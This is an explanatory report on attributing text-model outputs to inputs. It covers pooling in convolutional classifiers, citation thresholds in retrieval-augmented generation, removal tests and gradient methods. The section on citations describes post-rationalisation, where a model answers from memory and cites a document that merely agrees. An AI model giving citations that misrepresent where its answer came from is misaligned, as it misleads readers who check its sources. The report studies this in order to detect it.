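# Top-k pooling and threshold rules for attributing neural network outputs to their inputs

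## What it means to attribute an output to an input

Attributing a neural network's output to its input means stating which parts of the input led to the output. In this report, the input is text, such as a film review that a classifier labels positive or negative, or a question and several documents given to a language model to answer. An attribution can be shown as highlighted words, a number beside each sentence, or a citation at the end of a statement.

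Many of these attributions come from a model, or a program running alongside it, that scores every position in the text and then reduces the scores to a few. It keeps the largest score, keeps the k largest, or counts how many pass a threshold. People then read the selected inputs as the reason for the output. Whether they are right depends on where in the system the selection happens and what the scores measure.

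### From tokens to an output

A text model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and every step after that is arithmetic on vectors.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the convolutional classifiers of the 2010s, which Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, took apart. A window slides along the text and joins up the vectors of each run of two, three or four words. A filter, which is a set of learned weights of the same size as the window, scores every one of these short phrases: the model multiplies the filter's weights by the phrase's numbers, pair by pair, and adds up the products. With 50 filters, each phrase gets 50 scores. But a long review has more phrases than a short one, and the final layer can only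 take a fixed number of inputs. Pooling solves this by reducing a variable number of scores or vectors to a fixed number. These classifiers use max pooling, which keeps only the highest score a filter gives anywhere in the text. If $F_{ij}$ is the score of phrase $i$ under filter $j$, the rest of the computation is

$$p_j = \max\left(0,\ \max_i F_{ij}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \text{softmax}(Wp)$$

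where $W$ holds the weights of the final layer and softmax is a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers adding up to one, so that they can serve as probabilities.

Today's language models are mostly transformers, and they combine positions more softly. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the standard design. Each layer contains several attention heads. At position $i$, a head compares the vector there with the vectors at every position up to $i$, gets one score for each, and passes the scores through softmax. The results are the attention weights $a_{ij}$. The head then adds up the vectors in proportion to their weights:

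$$\text{head output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix. Attention is also pooling in the broad sense, because it combines many vectors into one. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so attention can give a position very little weight but never drops it entirely. The model adds the result to the vector at position $i$, transforms the sum, and repeats the process in the next layer. After the last layer, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

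After a transformer's first layer, the vector at a position no longer represents a single token, because attention has mixed in information from earlier ones. A high attribution score at the position of "Berlin" in a deep layer may therefore depend substantially on "Germany" three words earlier.

### Answers from retrieved documents

A language model that answers from its weights alone can only use what it learned in training, and it is hard to trace where a given fact came from. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) proposed giving the model documents to read. A retriever turns the question and every passage in a collection into vectors and picks the k passages whose vectors best match the question's. A generator then writes the answer from both the question and those passages. They used Wikipedia, split into 21 million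 passages of about 100 words, and trained with 5 or 10 passages per question. Many later systems put the retrieved passages into one prompt and add citations to the answer so that readers can check it.

A model that retrieves passages can still draw on information stored in its weights. On Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, the system built by Lewis and colleagues got 11.8% right among the cases where no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. When the model wrote a sentence about Ernest Hemingway's novels, it relied heavily on the passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* as it produced the word "Sun". That preference flattened out after the first token of the title, and the same generator could finish the title from "The Sun" without any passages. The tokens of a single title can therefore have different sources, which is a difficulty for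 any method that attributes a whole statement to one document.

### Three claims in one citation

A highlighted word or a citation can mean three things. The first is that some step of the computation selected the input. The second is that the input supports the output, meaning that a person who read the input would find that it confirms the output. This is groundedness, which studies of citations often call the correctness of the citation. The third is causal influence, meaning that a different input would have changed the output or made it less probable.

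The word "attribution" has been used in two senses. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) called the term overloaded and separated them. A corroborative attribution points to a source that supports the output, while a contributive attribution points to a source that influenced the model to produce it. The contributive sources that paper considered were training documents. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) applied the distinction to documents in the prompt.

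*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) includes a small example that distinguishes all three claims. The question is "What is the capital of Germany?" and the answer is "Berlin". Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and Document 2 states that Berlin has the best night-life.

Suppose the model learned the answer in training and would give it without any documents, and its citation step searches for a passage containing the word "Berlin" and selects document 2. The model then cites document 2, which neither supports the answer nor caused it. Document 1 supports the answer, but no step selected it and it had no effect. A weaker model might give Bonn and Berlin nearly equal probability and make no use of document 1 in choosing between them. If the name in document 2 makes it answer Berlin and it cites document 1, then document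 2 caused the answer but neither supports it nor is cited.

A passage can easily influence a statement without supporting it. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, a model can misread a passage and write something false. No passage supports the false statement, but the misread passage produced it, and a person debugging the system would want to see that passage.

A model may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite document 1 because it happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same answer and citation as when the model took the fact from document 1, so checking the citation against the document can't distinguish the two cases. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal impact on it.

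### The removal test

The usual way to look for causal influence is to take the input away. Delete it, run the model again, and measure the change in the output. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this to text classifiers, erasing one word at a time and recording the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. For a language model the standard version holds the original response fixed and asks how probable it remains. Write $R$ for the response, $Q$ for the question, $C$ for the documents and $s_i$ for the one removed:

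$$\Delta_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus s_i,\ Q)$$

Recent work still builds on this quantity: *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents a method for estimating it with provable guarantees.

If "Berlin" has probability 0.9 with document 1 in the prompt and 0.6 without it, the natural log of its probability drops by 0.41. If the model can answer without the document and the probability only falls from 0.98 to 0.97, the drop is 0.01. The score can also be negative. Li and colleagues found that erasing "bonehead" from the phrase "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" made the correct label, strongly positive, more probable, so the word had influenced the classifier in the wrong direction.

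There are several ways to delete part of the input and run the model again. The deleted unit can be a word, a sentence or a whole document. The experimenter can cut the text out or replace it with a placeholder. The experimenter can also remove the k highest-scoring sources together, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues do to compare attribution methods. They rate one method above another if removing its top k sources lowers the probability of the response more.

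One way to attribute a single statement inside a longer answer is to keep the earlier part of the answer fixed and measure how deleting a document changes the probability of that statement alone. This is reasonable, but if the first sentence of the answer already repeats a fact from document 1, the second sentence can draw on the first, and deleting document 1 may then barely change the second sentence's probability.

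The test therefore measures how far this model's output depends on this input while everything else stays fixed, which is narrower than identifying where the answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, note that when another retrieved passage or the model's memory can supply the same value, removing one passage produces only a small drop, whichever source the model actually used. A large drop is thus good evidence that the passage mattered, but a small one is harder to interpret. Treating the individual drops as a complete account also assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*.

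### Pooling inside the model and rules applied afterwards

Some selection steps are part of the computation that produces the output, while others use numbers collected from that computation only to report on it. Checking whether a different selection rule could change the output distinguishes the two.

Max pooling is part of the computation. If a filter gives three phrases the scores 0.2, 1.7 and 0.9, the final layer receives only 1.7. It would receive the same input if the third phrase had scored 1.5. Replacing the maximum with an average would change that input to 0.93, which may well change the classification. Because max pooling discards every score but the highest, Jacovi and colleagues can state without an experiment that phrases which no filter pools do not influence the classifier's decision.

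The guarantee covers the discarded phrases but establishes much less about the selected ones. The final layer may give a filter's score a weight close to zero, in which case the phrase that filter selected has almost no effect on the output through it. And if someone deletes the selected phrase, the filter takes the runner-up's score instead, so its value falls from 1.7 to 0.9, a loss of 0.8 rather than 1.7. If the runner-up had scored 1.6, the loss would be only 0.1. (Deleting words also creates new phrases where the gap closes, so this calculation is a simplification.) We know by construction which phrases were selected, but whether any of them caused the output, in the sense of the removal test, remains an open question.

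Retrieval works the same way on a larger scale. Passages ranked below the top k never reach the generator, so they cannot affect the output it generates from the passages it receives.

Citation rules usually sit on the other side of the line. They start from contribution scores, numbers said to measure how much one document or input token contributed to one output token. Worledge and colleagues give the general form. Let $z$ be a piece of output, $s$ a source, $v$ a scoring function and $\alpha$ a cutoff; the attributions are then all the pairs that reach the cutoff:

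$$\mathcal{A} = \{(z, s) : v(z, s) \ge \alpha\}$$

In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) filter token-level scores and merge the remaining ones into a list of cited documents. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) similarly uses a proportion rule, which cites a document if its contribution score passes a threshold on more than a set share of a statement's tokens. Raising the cutoff in such a rule removes citations but doesn't change the answer, because nothing in the model depends on the rule. A document below the cutoff may still have shaped the answer, since its vectors went through every layer along with the rest.

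A report of this kind can be wrong because the rule discards an input that mattered or because the scores were poor. Attention weights are the obvious choice for scores because the model already computes them. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note that averaging these weights across heads has proved unreliable for predicting the effect of removing an input. They instead use removals to learn how much each head should count. Removing inputs measures their effect more directly, but each removal requires another run of the model.

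An attribution can help people even if it is wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the highlighted content words and would make better decisions, but the highlights would still misrepresent how the model reached its output. They regard a heat-map over a text as a claim about which parts matter to the model, and think that claim needs to be tested.

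Citations that the model writes itself fit neither description neatly. The citation marker is itself an output token, with its own causes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced those causes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, by copying internal values between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. The decision to cite depended heavily on matching names, such as "Uganda" in both the document and the question, and could happen in parallel with producing the answer. Deleting document 1 from the Berlin example might therefore remove the citation without changing the answer "Berlin".

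## Max pooling and k-max pooling in convolutional text models

Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, built an early text network with max pooling. It labelled words rather than sentences, and its hardest task was to find each word's semantic role. In "John ate the apple", John is the eater and the apple is the thing eaten. A word's role depends on a verb that may be many words away, so a window of a few words around it can miss the verb. Their network scored windows along the whole sentence and pooled the results. To mark the word being labelled and the verb, they extended every word's vector with numbers encoding its distance from each of the two.

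In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) kept the maximum rather than the average because most words in a sentence have no bearing on the role of one particular word, so averaging over all of them makes little sense. They also counted how many of their network's 300 filters had their maximum at each position in a sentence. Most of the maxima fell near the verb ("report") and near the word to be labelled ("proposed" in one case, "often" in another). This is encouraging, but the network received the distances to those two words as inputs, and the count treats every maximum as equally important, whatever its effect on the label.

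Max pooling soon became the most common choice for text, followed by average pooling, according to *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (Goldberg, 2015).

### A one-layer classifier, step by step

*Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) adapted the design to label whole sentences, using the same steps as the classifiers in the previous section. Each word's vector has 300 numbers, which in most of Kim's versions came from an earlier model trained on 100 billion words of Google News. A filter $h$ words wide therefore has $300h$ weights and scores $n-h+1$ phrases in a sentence of $n$ words. Kim sets negative scores to zero before taking the maximum, which gives the same result as doing so afterwards.

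Kim used filters three, four and five words wide, 100 of each. An eight-word sentence contains six three-word phrases, five four-word phrases and four five-word phrases, so the filters produce 1,500 scores. Max pooling reduces these to 300, one per filter, which go to the output layer. A forty-word sentence is also reduced to 300 numbers.

During training, Kim also set a random half of the 300 pooled numbers to zero at each step. This technique, called dropout, stops the output layer from relying on any single filter, and it improved performance by a relative 2–4%. It probably also makes filters overlap, since a network that loses half its pooled numbers at each step does better if several filters respond to the same thing.

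The following made-up film review shows what pooling keeps. Suppose a filter one word wide has learned to respond to praise:

| | slow | start | but | superb | acting | and | moving | finale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter score | -1 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Max pooling | | | | kept | | | | |
| k-max pooling, k = 3 | | | | kept | | | kept | kept |

Max pooling keeps 4.0, the score of "superb". If the output layer gives this filter a weight of 0.5 for the positive class, the filter adds 2.0 to that class's score. "Moving" adds nothing through this filter, although it scored almost as high. It may still affect the output through other filters, each of which has its own maximum.

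### Tracing a pooled value back to its phrase

The pooled number 4.0 doesn't identify a word, but a program can record the position of each maximum as the network computes it. In a one-layer network, that is enough to divide the entire class score among phrases. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, set out the procedure. Write $a_j$ for the position of the phrase that gave filter $j$ its maximum $p_j$, and $M_{cj}$ for the weight that links filter $j$ to class $c$. The share of phrase $i$ in the score of class $c$ is then

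$$s_{c,i} = \sum_{j\,:\,a_j = i} M_{cj}\, p_j$$

A phrase that is not the maximum for any filter has a share of zero. If no phrases tie for a maximum, the shares of all phrases add up to the class score, apart from a constant that is the same for every text.

The next step is to divide a phrase's share among its words. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a filter's score is a sum with one term for each word. One of their filters, trained on electronics reviews, gave "still working perfect" a score of 6.42, with 1.58 from "still", 1.22 from "working" and 3.62 from "perfect". Cheng and colleagues turn such terms into fractions, multiply them by the phrase's share, and, for each word, add the results over all the phrases that contain it.

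They tried the procedure on a classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The classifier was more than 99% confident that "how long would it take to get from earth to mars" asks for a number, and the procedure traced the decision to "how long". They then searched the training data for questions with the same pattern, to see where the classifier could have learned it. When the procedure traced an unlikely class to a pattern such as "what is the", the same search could find the training questions behind the association.

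They also warn that the result can mislead if every phrase scores below zero under some filter. The maximum is then the least negative score, and the phrase with that score receives a share for a pattern it doesn't match. Setting negative scores to zero, as Kim does, avoids this.

The shares show exactly how the network added up this one score, but a phrase's share is not the effect of deleting it. In the film review, "superb" has a share of 2.0, but without it the filter would still contribute 1.9 through "moving".

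### Why the training signal passes only through the winner

A network learns by making small changes to its weights that reduce its error. To find them, it computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error changes as each number in the network changes. It does so backwards from the output, layer by layer. If $C$ is the error and $F_{ij}$ the score of phrase $i$ under filter $j$, the rule for a max-pooling layer, as Collobert and colleagues derive it, is

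$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial F_{ij}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial C}{\partial p_j} & \text{if } i = a_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, raising the score of "superb" from 4.0 to 4.1 raises the pooled value by the same amount. Raising the score of "moving" from 3.8 to 3.9 does not change the pooled value, because 4.0 is still the maximum, so the gradient at "moving" is zero.

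If the network scores this review too low in training, the update strengthens the filter's response to "superb" and adjusts that word's vector. The word "moving" does not affect the filter's update here, although it may in another sentence where it has the highest score. Over many sentences, this trains each filter on the phrases it already scores highest, which helps explain why filters specialise.

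A zero gradient shows only that a small change would have no effect. Had "moving" scored 4.3, it would have replaced "superb" and raised the pooled value by 0.3. (At an exact tie the maximum has no well-defined gradient, and Collobert and colleagues simply skip that training step.)

### Keeping k values instead of one

The main early criticism of max pooling came from Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014), in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*. A maximum is the same whether a pattern occurs once or five times. In the example, the filter's maximum is 4.0 both for the whole review and for "slow start but superb acting", so the second piece of praise makes no difference. Max pooling discards the order in which patterns occur. It also reduces the whole sentence to one number per filter in a single step, which they thought excessive even for sentences of moderate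 length.

Their replacement, k-max pooling, keeps the $k$ highest scores in a sequence, in their original order. With $k=3$, the review becomes (4.0, 3.8, 0.6), for "superb", "moving" and "finale". The output layer can now respond to both strong scores. It could also distinguish this review from one in which "moving" came before "superb", since the first two values would be swapped. But k-max pooling doesn't record how far apart the words were, and it preserves order only within one filter's list. If one filter keeps "slow" and another keeps "superb", the pooled numbers don't show which came first.

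"Finale" is in the list only because the rule always keeps three values. Its score of 0.6 is much closer to the zeros than to 3.8, and setting $k=2$ would exclude it. This is a new problem for anyone who reads the kept words as the reason for the output. Max pooling can select a low-scoring phrase only if every other phrase scores lower, whereas k-max pooling can do so even when other phrases score high.

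The weight that multiplies a word's score also depends on the other words in the list. In a one-layer network with $k=3$, the output layer has separate weights for the first, second and third kept values. If "start" had scored 0.7 instead of 0, the list would be (0.7, 4.0, 3.8). "Superb" would move from first place to second and get a different weight, even though its score had not changed.

Kalchbrenner and colleagues stacked several layers of filters and pooling, so that later filters could combine what earlier ones had found. They kept more values in the early layers than in the last, with $k$ depending on the length of the sentence. In a network of $L$ layers, the number kept at layer $l$ for a sentence of $s$ words is

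$$k_l = \max\left(k_{\text{top}},\ \left\lceil \frac{L-l}{L}\, s \right\rceil\right)$$

where $k_{\text{top}}$ is a fixed number for the last layer and the half-brackets mean rounding up. They call this dynamic k-max pooling. For an 18-word sentence in a network with three layers and $k_{\text{top}} = 3$, the layers keep 12, 6 and 3 values. The idea is that simple patterns, such as a positive word, can occur more often in a sentence than complex ones, such as a negated clause, so the network needs more room for them.

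The first layer is therefore not very selective, and being selected there is almost no evidence that a word is important. For the eight-word review, the same network would keep 6, 3 and 3 values. If the first layer used the praise filter from the example, it would drop only "slow" and one of the four words that scored zero.

### Four experiments

Kalchbrenner and colleagues tested their Dynamic Convolutional Neural Network (DCNN) on four tasks. The first two were to classify sentences from film reviews, either as positive or negative (6,920 training sentences and 1,821 test sentences) or into five grades from negative to positive (8,544 and 2,210). The third was to sort questions into six types, such as questions about a person or a place (5,452 and 500). For the fourth, they trained the network on 1.6 million tweets that other researchers had labelled automatically by their emoticons, and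 tested it on about 400 tweets labelled by hand.

Kalchbrenner et al. compared the DCNN with published results and with two simple networks of their own. The Max-TDNN has one layer of filters and max pooling. The neural bag of words adds up the word vectors and ignores their order. Kim later tested one-layer max-pooling classifiers on three of the same tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

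| Model | Reviews, 2 classes | Reviews, 5 classes | Questions | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-TDNN | 77.1 | 37.4 | 84.4 | 78.8 |
| Neural bag of words | 80.5 | 42.4 | 88.2 | 80.9 |
| Best published result they compared | 85.4 | 45.7 | 95.0 | 83.0 |
| DCNN | 86.8 | 48.5 | 93.0 | 87.4 |
| Kim, random starting vectors | 82.7 | 45.0 | 91.2 | – |
| Kim, pretrained vectors, adjusted in training | 87.2 | 48.0 | 93.6 | – |

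The DCNN ranked first among the models compared on three of the four tasks. On tweets, it made about a quarter fewer errors than the best earlier classifier. On questions, a system with 60 hand-written rules did better, but the paper reports that the difference between the DCNN and the other strong systems was not statistically significant. The DCNN used no hand-written rules or grammatical analysis.

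The Max-TDNN did worse than adding up the word vectors on every task. Kalchbrenner and colleagues thought this was probably because max pooling throws away most of the words' sentiment. Kim's results make that doubtful. On the five-class task, Kim got 45.0% with what he called essentially the same architecture, against the Max-TDNN's 37.4%. Both models started from random word vectors. He attributed the gap to having more filters and several widths. As Kalchbrenner and colleagues describe it, the Max-TDNN on film reviews takes one maximum for each of the 48 dimensions of its word vectors, so its output layer receives 48 numbers, while Kim's receives 300.

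When both networks started with random vectors, the DCNN still beat Kim's by about four points on the two-class reviews. But the DCNN also has two layers where Kim's has one, and its filters run past the ends of the sentence so that words at the edges count as much as the rest. None of these experiments changed only the pooling. Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, including Kalchbrenner and Blunsom, simplified the DCNN's filters but kept the k-max pooling in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (2014). On 359 test tweets, their version made 46 errors, the DCNN 45 and the Max-TDNN 76. The DCNN's unusual filters were therefore not the source of its advantage, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the second layer from that of the pooling. Kim's best networks, which used pretrained vectors, matched the DCNN while keeping only one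 value per filter, so a network can evidently do well on short texts without counting how often a filter responds.

Kalchbrenner and colleagues also looked at what the filters had learned. The first layer of the two-class network has 288 feature detectors, each of which scores seven-word phrases. For each detector, they ranked all such phrases in the validation and test sentences by score. One detector gave its highest scores to praise, such as "lovely comedic moments and several fine performances", and another to complaints. A third responded to negation, with "not" or "n't" in its top phrases, and a fourth to "too", as in "either too serious or too lighthearted". They also found detectors for constructions such as "as ... as" and "with ... that".

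These lists show that some detectors respond to recognisable patterns, including patterns whose words are separated by other words. But the lists cover only the top five phrases for four of the 288 detectors, and they don't measure how much any detector affected the classification.

### Why stacking makes tracing harder

In principle, one can trace the computation back through the DCNN. Kalchbrenner and colleagues describe each sentence as producing a graph in which every value is linked to the values used to compute it. Pooling removes the values it doesn't select, and those left after the final pooling step connect to the output. A later filter combines values that are adjacent after pooling, so it can join phrases that were far apart in the sentence. They compare the graph to a grammatical parse tree, though its links need not follow grammar.

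The graph for even one sentence is very dense. In the network they used for two-class reviews, the first layer's filters are seven words wide and run past both ends of the sentence, so each produces 24 scores for an 18-word sentence. The first pooling step keeps nine of these. The second layer's filters cover five neighbouring scores among those nine, and the last pooling step keeps four values. Each of these values depends on five first-layer scores, which each depend on seven words, whereas a value kept by pooling in Kim's network depends on one phrase of three to five words.

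The DCNN's first layer has six sets of filters, and the second layer adds up the results from all six. The network also adds neighbouring rows of scores together in pairs, a step called folding. One value at the top can therefore depend on as many as 60 values from the first layer ($5 \times 6 \times 2$). Pooling also runs separately on each row, so the third value kept in one row may come from the start of the sentence and the third value kept in another from the end. The second layer combines these values as if they came from the same position.

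The score also can no longer be divided exactly among the inputs. After each pooling step the DCNN applies the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from -1 to 1. Two inputs of 1 each give tanh(2), about 0.96, while either one alone gives tanh(1), about 0.76. The two separate effects add up to more than the joint one, so there is no single correct way to split the 0.96 between them. In a one-layer network the pooled values go straight into a weighted sum, so this problem doesn't arise.

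A value that pooling discards still has no further effect, but a word drops out of the computation only if pooling discards every phrase that contains it, in every row. In this network each word is in seven phrases, and the first layer pools 144 rows separately. Almost every word probably survives in at least one row, so the guarantee that made max pooling attractive for attribution rules out very few words.

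### Using gradients to find the important sentences

Gradients offer a way around this, because they can be computed through any number of layers. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, applied them to a related network for whole film reviews. The first of its two levels turns each sentence into a vector, using the same filters for every sentence and k-max pooling with $k=4$. The second runs 15 filters over the sequence of sentence vectors, five sentences at a time, and keeps the two highest values from each filter. The classifier uses these 30 numbers to label the review positive or negative.

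The model has a separate sentence level by design, so that each sentence's contribution can be separated from the others. If filters ran over the whole review as one string of words, no set of numbers would belong to a single sentence. Even with the sentence level, tracing back the values kept by pooling would only lead to groups of up to five sentences, and 30 such groups could easily cover all of a short review.

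Instead, they let the network classify the review and then computed the error as if the opposite label were correct. The gradient of this error indicates which parts of the input would change the verdict most. For sentence $i$, the importance score is

$$w_i = \langle \delta_i,\ f_s(x_i) \rangle$$

where $f_s(x_i)$ is the sentence's vector, $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the error at that vector, and the brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers pair by pair and adding up the products. The program ranks the sentences by this score and extracts the top few. The pooling rule still applies here, since the gradient passes only through the selected values. A sentence that appears in none of the selected groups gets a score of zero.

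The score uses a linear approximation of the network's error, which works for small changes. Deleting a sentence is a large change and can alter which groups the pooling step selects, so $w_i$ may be a poor estimate of the effect of deletion. For single words, the method also ignores the sign of the score, so a word that counts against the verdict can rank as high as one that supports it.

To test the extracts, they trained a separate naive Bayes classifier, which works from word frequencies, on full reviews and then gave it only the extracted sentences from the 25,000 test reviews. It was right on 83.04% of full reviews, 81.71% with two sentences per review chosen by the network, and 74.48% with two random sentences. With the first and last sentence it was right on only 68.62%, probably because many reviews open with where the writer saw the film or with the plot.

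This is good evidence that the selected sentences express the reviewer's opinion, but weaker evidence about why the network classified the review as it did, because a different classifier labelled the extracts. Denil and colleagues didn't delete the selected sentences and rerun their own network. They applied the same gradient method to a much simpler model that just adds up word vectors, and its two-sentence extracts gave 80.39%. Most of the improvement over random selection therefore didn't require filters or pooling, which suggests that success on the test depends mainly on finding sentences with strongly positive or negative words.

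### Pooling the n-th highest value

All of these methods are based on the assumption that a high score marks an important phrase. Madasu and Rao (2019) challenged that assumption in *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*. They took a classifier based on Kim's and replaced each filter's maximum score with its $n$-th highest. The praise filter would output 3.8 for the film review with $n=2$ and 0.6 with $n=3$. If the highest scores are the most important, accuracy should fall as $n$ rises. On five datasets of reviews, questions and other sentences, accuracy went up and down with no clear pattern. They concluded that the size of a score has no apparent relation to its importance for the task.

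How to interpret this depends on whether they trained a new network for each $n$, and they don't say that they did. They do describe training a network while varying the filter width in a neighbouring experiment, so retraining is plausible here too.

If they did retrain, the training signal for $n=2$ passed through the second-highest score, and the filters adapted until that score was useful. A filter could have learned, for instance, to score at least two words highly in every positive review. The experiment would then show that networks can learn to classify from the second- or third-highest score about as well as from the highest. It would provide little evidence about an ordinary max-pooling network, whose filters have learned to put the useful information in the maximum.

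If they instead trained one network with max pooling and changed $n$ only afterwards, the output layer would have learned to use maxima but would then receive lower scores. In the film review, every value of $n$ from 4 to 7 gives zero, so this filter's evidence of praise would be lost. If accuracy still didn't fall, that would be much stronger evidence that the highest scores weren't essential. A fixed network would probably get steadily worse as $n$ increased, especially on short sentences, so the irregular results fit retraining better, but the experiment as described can't settle the matter.

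Either reading is complicated by the overlap between neighbouring phrases in a network with filters several words wide. For example, "but superb acting" and "superb acting and" both contain "superb", and the second-highest phrase may well owe its score to the same word as the highest. Replacing one with the other then selects a different phrase based on the same evidence.

Madasu and Rao also examined sentences that a classifier with one-word filters had got wrong, and counted how often each word supplied the maximum. In "it is also stupider", nearly half or more of the maxima came from "is". In "rainy days and movies about the disintegration of families always get me down", almost none came from "disintegration". These cases are more direct evidence against treating selection as importance, since they show uninformative words supplying the pooled values of a trained network. But they were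 chosen from the network's mistakes, and the counts do not reflect how high the scores were or how the output layer weighted them. Every filter has a maximum even when nothing in the sentence matches its pattern, so "is" may have supplied many maxima that were too low to matter. Jacovi and colleagues test this possibility with a separate threshold for each filter.

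## Which pooled phrases the classifier uses

Max pooling selects a phrase for every filter, even when nothing in the text fits the filter's pattern, so some pooled phrases may mean little. Earlier explanations of these classifiers still highlighted every pooled phrase. Jacovi and colleagues divide the phrases into deliberate ones, which a filter selects because they score high, and accidental ones, which it selects despite a low score because no other phrase scored higher. A high score probably means that the phrase is informative about the class.

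The final layer receives only the scores, not the words, so any difference in how the network treats the two groups must come from the scores. Jacovi and colleagues assume that each filter has a threshold, that values above it carry information about the class, and that the classifier can ignore values below it.

### A threshold for each filter

To find the thresholds, they first give each filter a class identity, which is the class that its score raises most. If $W_{kj}$ is the final layer's weight for class $k$ and filter $j$, the class identity is

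$$c_j = \arg\max_k W_{kj}$$

They then run the trained classifier over a set of texts. For each text $i$ they record the filter's pooled value $p_j^i$ and the class $c^i$ that the network predicts. Among the texts whose pooled value is at least $t$, the purity is the share for which the prediction matches the filter's class identity:

$$\text{purity}_j(t) = \frac{\left|\{i : p_j^i \ge t \text{ and } c^i = c_j\}\right|}{\left|\{i : p_j^i \ge t\}\right|}$$

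Here is a made-up case of eight reviews and a filter whose class identity is positive:

| Pooled value | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | pos. | pos. | neg. | pos. | pos. | neg. | neg. | neg. |
| Purity with the threshold here | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Jacovi and colleagues take the lowest threshold that reaches a purity of 0.75, a level that worked well in their experiments. Here that threshold is 2.0, so the three lowest values count as accidental.

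Purity measures how often a high value goes together with the filter's class, not how much the value contributed to the prediction. The 3.5 in the table may come from "superb acting" in an otherwise hostile review. The filter raised the positive score there, but other filters outweighed it, so the review lowers the filter's purity. Conversely, purity can be high for a filter that has almost no effect on the result because its weights for both classes are nearly equal. This can happen if favourable reviews tend to contain the words it responds to, because other filters respond to the same praise and produce the positive prediction.

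The threshold also depends on the rest of the network and on the data. Jacovi and colleagues note that in a network with more filters, each filter's class matches the prediction less often, so the same purity requirement discards more phrases. If a network labelled 80% of texts positive, a positive filter would have a purity of 0.8 even without a threshold, and none of its phrases would count as accidental. Their film-review set is evenly split between the classes, which largely avoids this problem.

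In a later study, *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg showed that a model's internal vectors can contain information that the model doesn't use for its predictions. They tested BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A simple classifier given BERT's vectors could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a grammatical phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer. But when they removed this information from the vectors, BERT predicted words as well as before. Removing the part of speech, such as noun or verb, cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%.

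Any change to the vectors might do some damage, so they also removed an equal number of random directions, which left accuracy at 90%. Their removal method also had flaws. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that removing random directions did more damage than the original targeted method in two of three cases. This did not happen with two newer methods.

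### Dropping the values below the threshold

Jacovi and colleagues also tested their thresholds by removal. Their classifiers normally apply a ReLU, the step that sets negative pooled values to zero. They replaced it with a function that sets every value below the filter's own threshold to zero:

$$\text{threshold}(p_j, t_j) = \begin{cases} p_j & \text{if } p_j \ge t_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

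With the purity requirement at 0.75, this removed roughly 44% of the pooled values on a set of about 10,000 short film reviews, and accuracy rose slightly. Results on a set of electronics reviews were similar. One filter in the film-review network lost 99.99% of its values, which effectively removed it from the network without reducing accuracy.

This is good evidence that the network as a whole doesn't need those values to classify most reviews correctly, since setting them to zero should otherwise have lowered its accuracy. Removing a random 44% of the values would provide a useful comparison, much as Elazar and colleagues removed random directions. Dropout trains Kim's classifiers to tolerate such losses, so a network with overlapping filters might also keep its accuracy after a random removal. If it did, the original result would be weak evidence that the thresholds are in the right place.

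The filter that lost nearly everything also shows a weakness in the rule. In a set of 10,000 reviews, 0.01% is a single review. With only one review above the threshold, purity is either 0 or 1, so a filter can reach 0.75 at the top of its range by luck. This filter's failure at every lower threshold does show that its values had little to do with the predictions.

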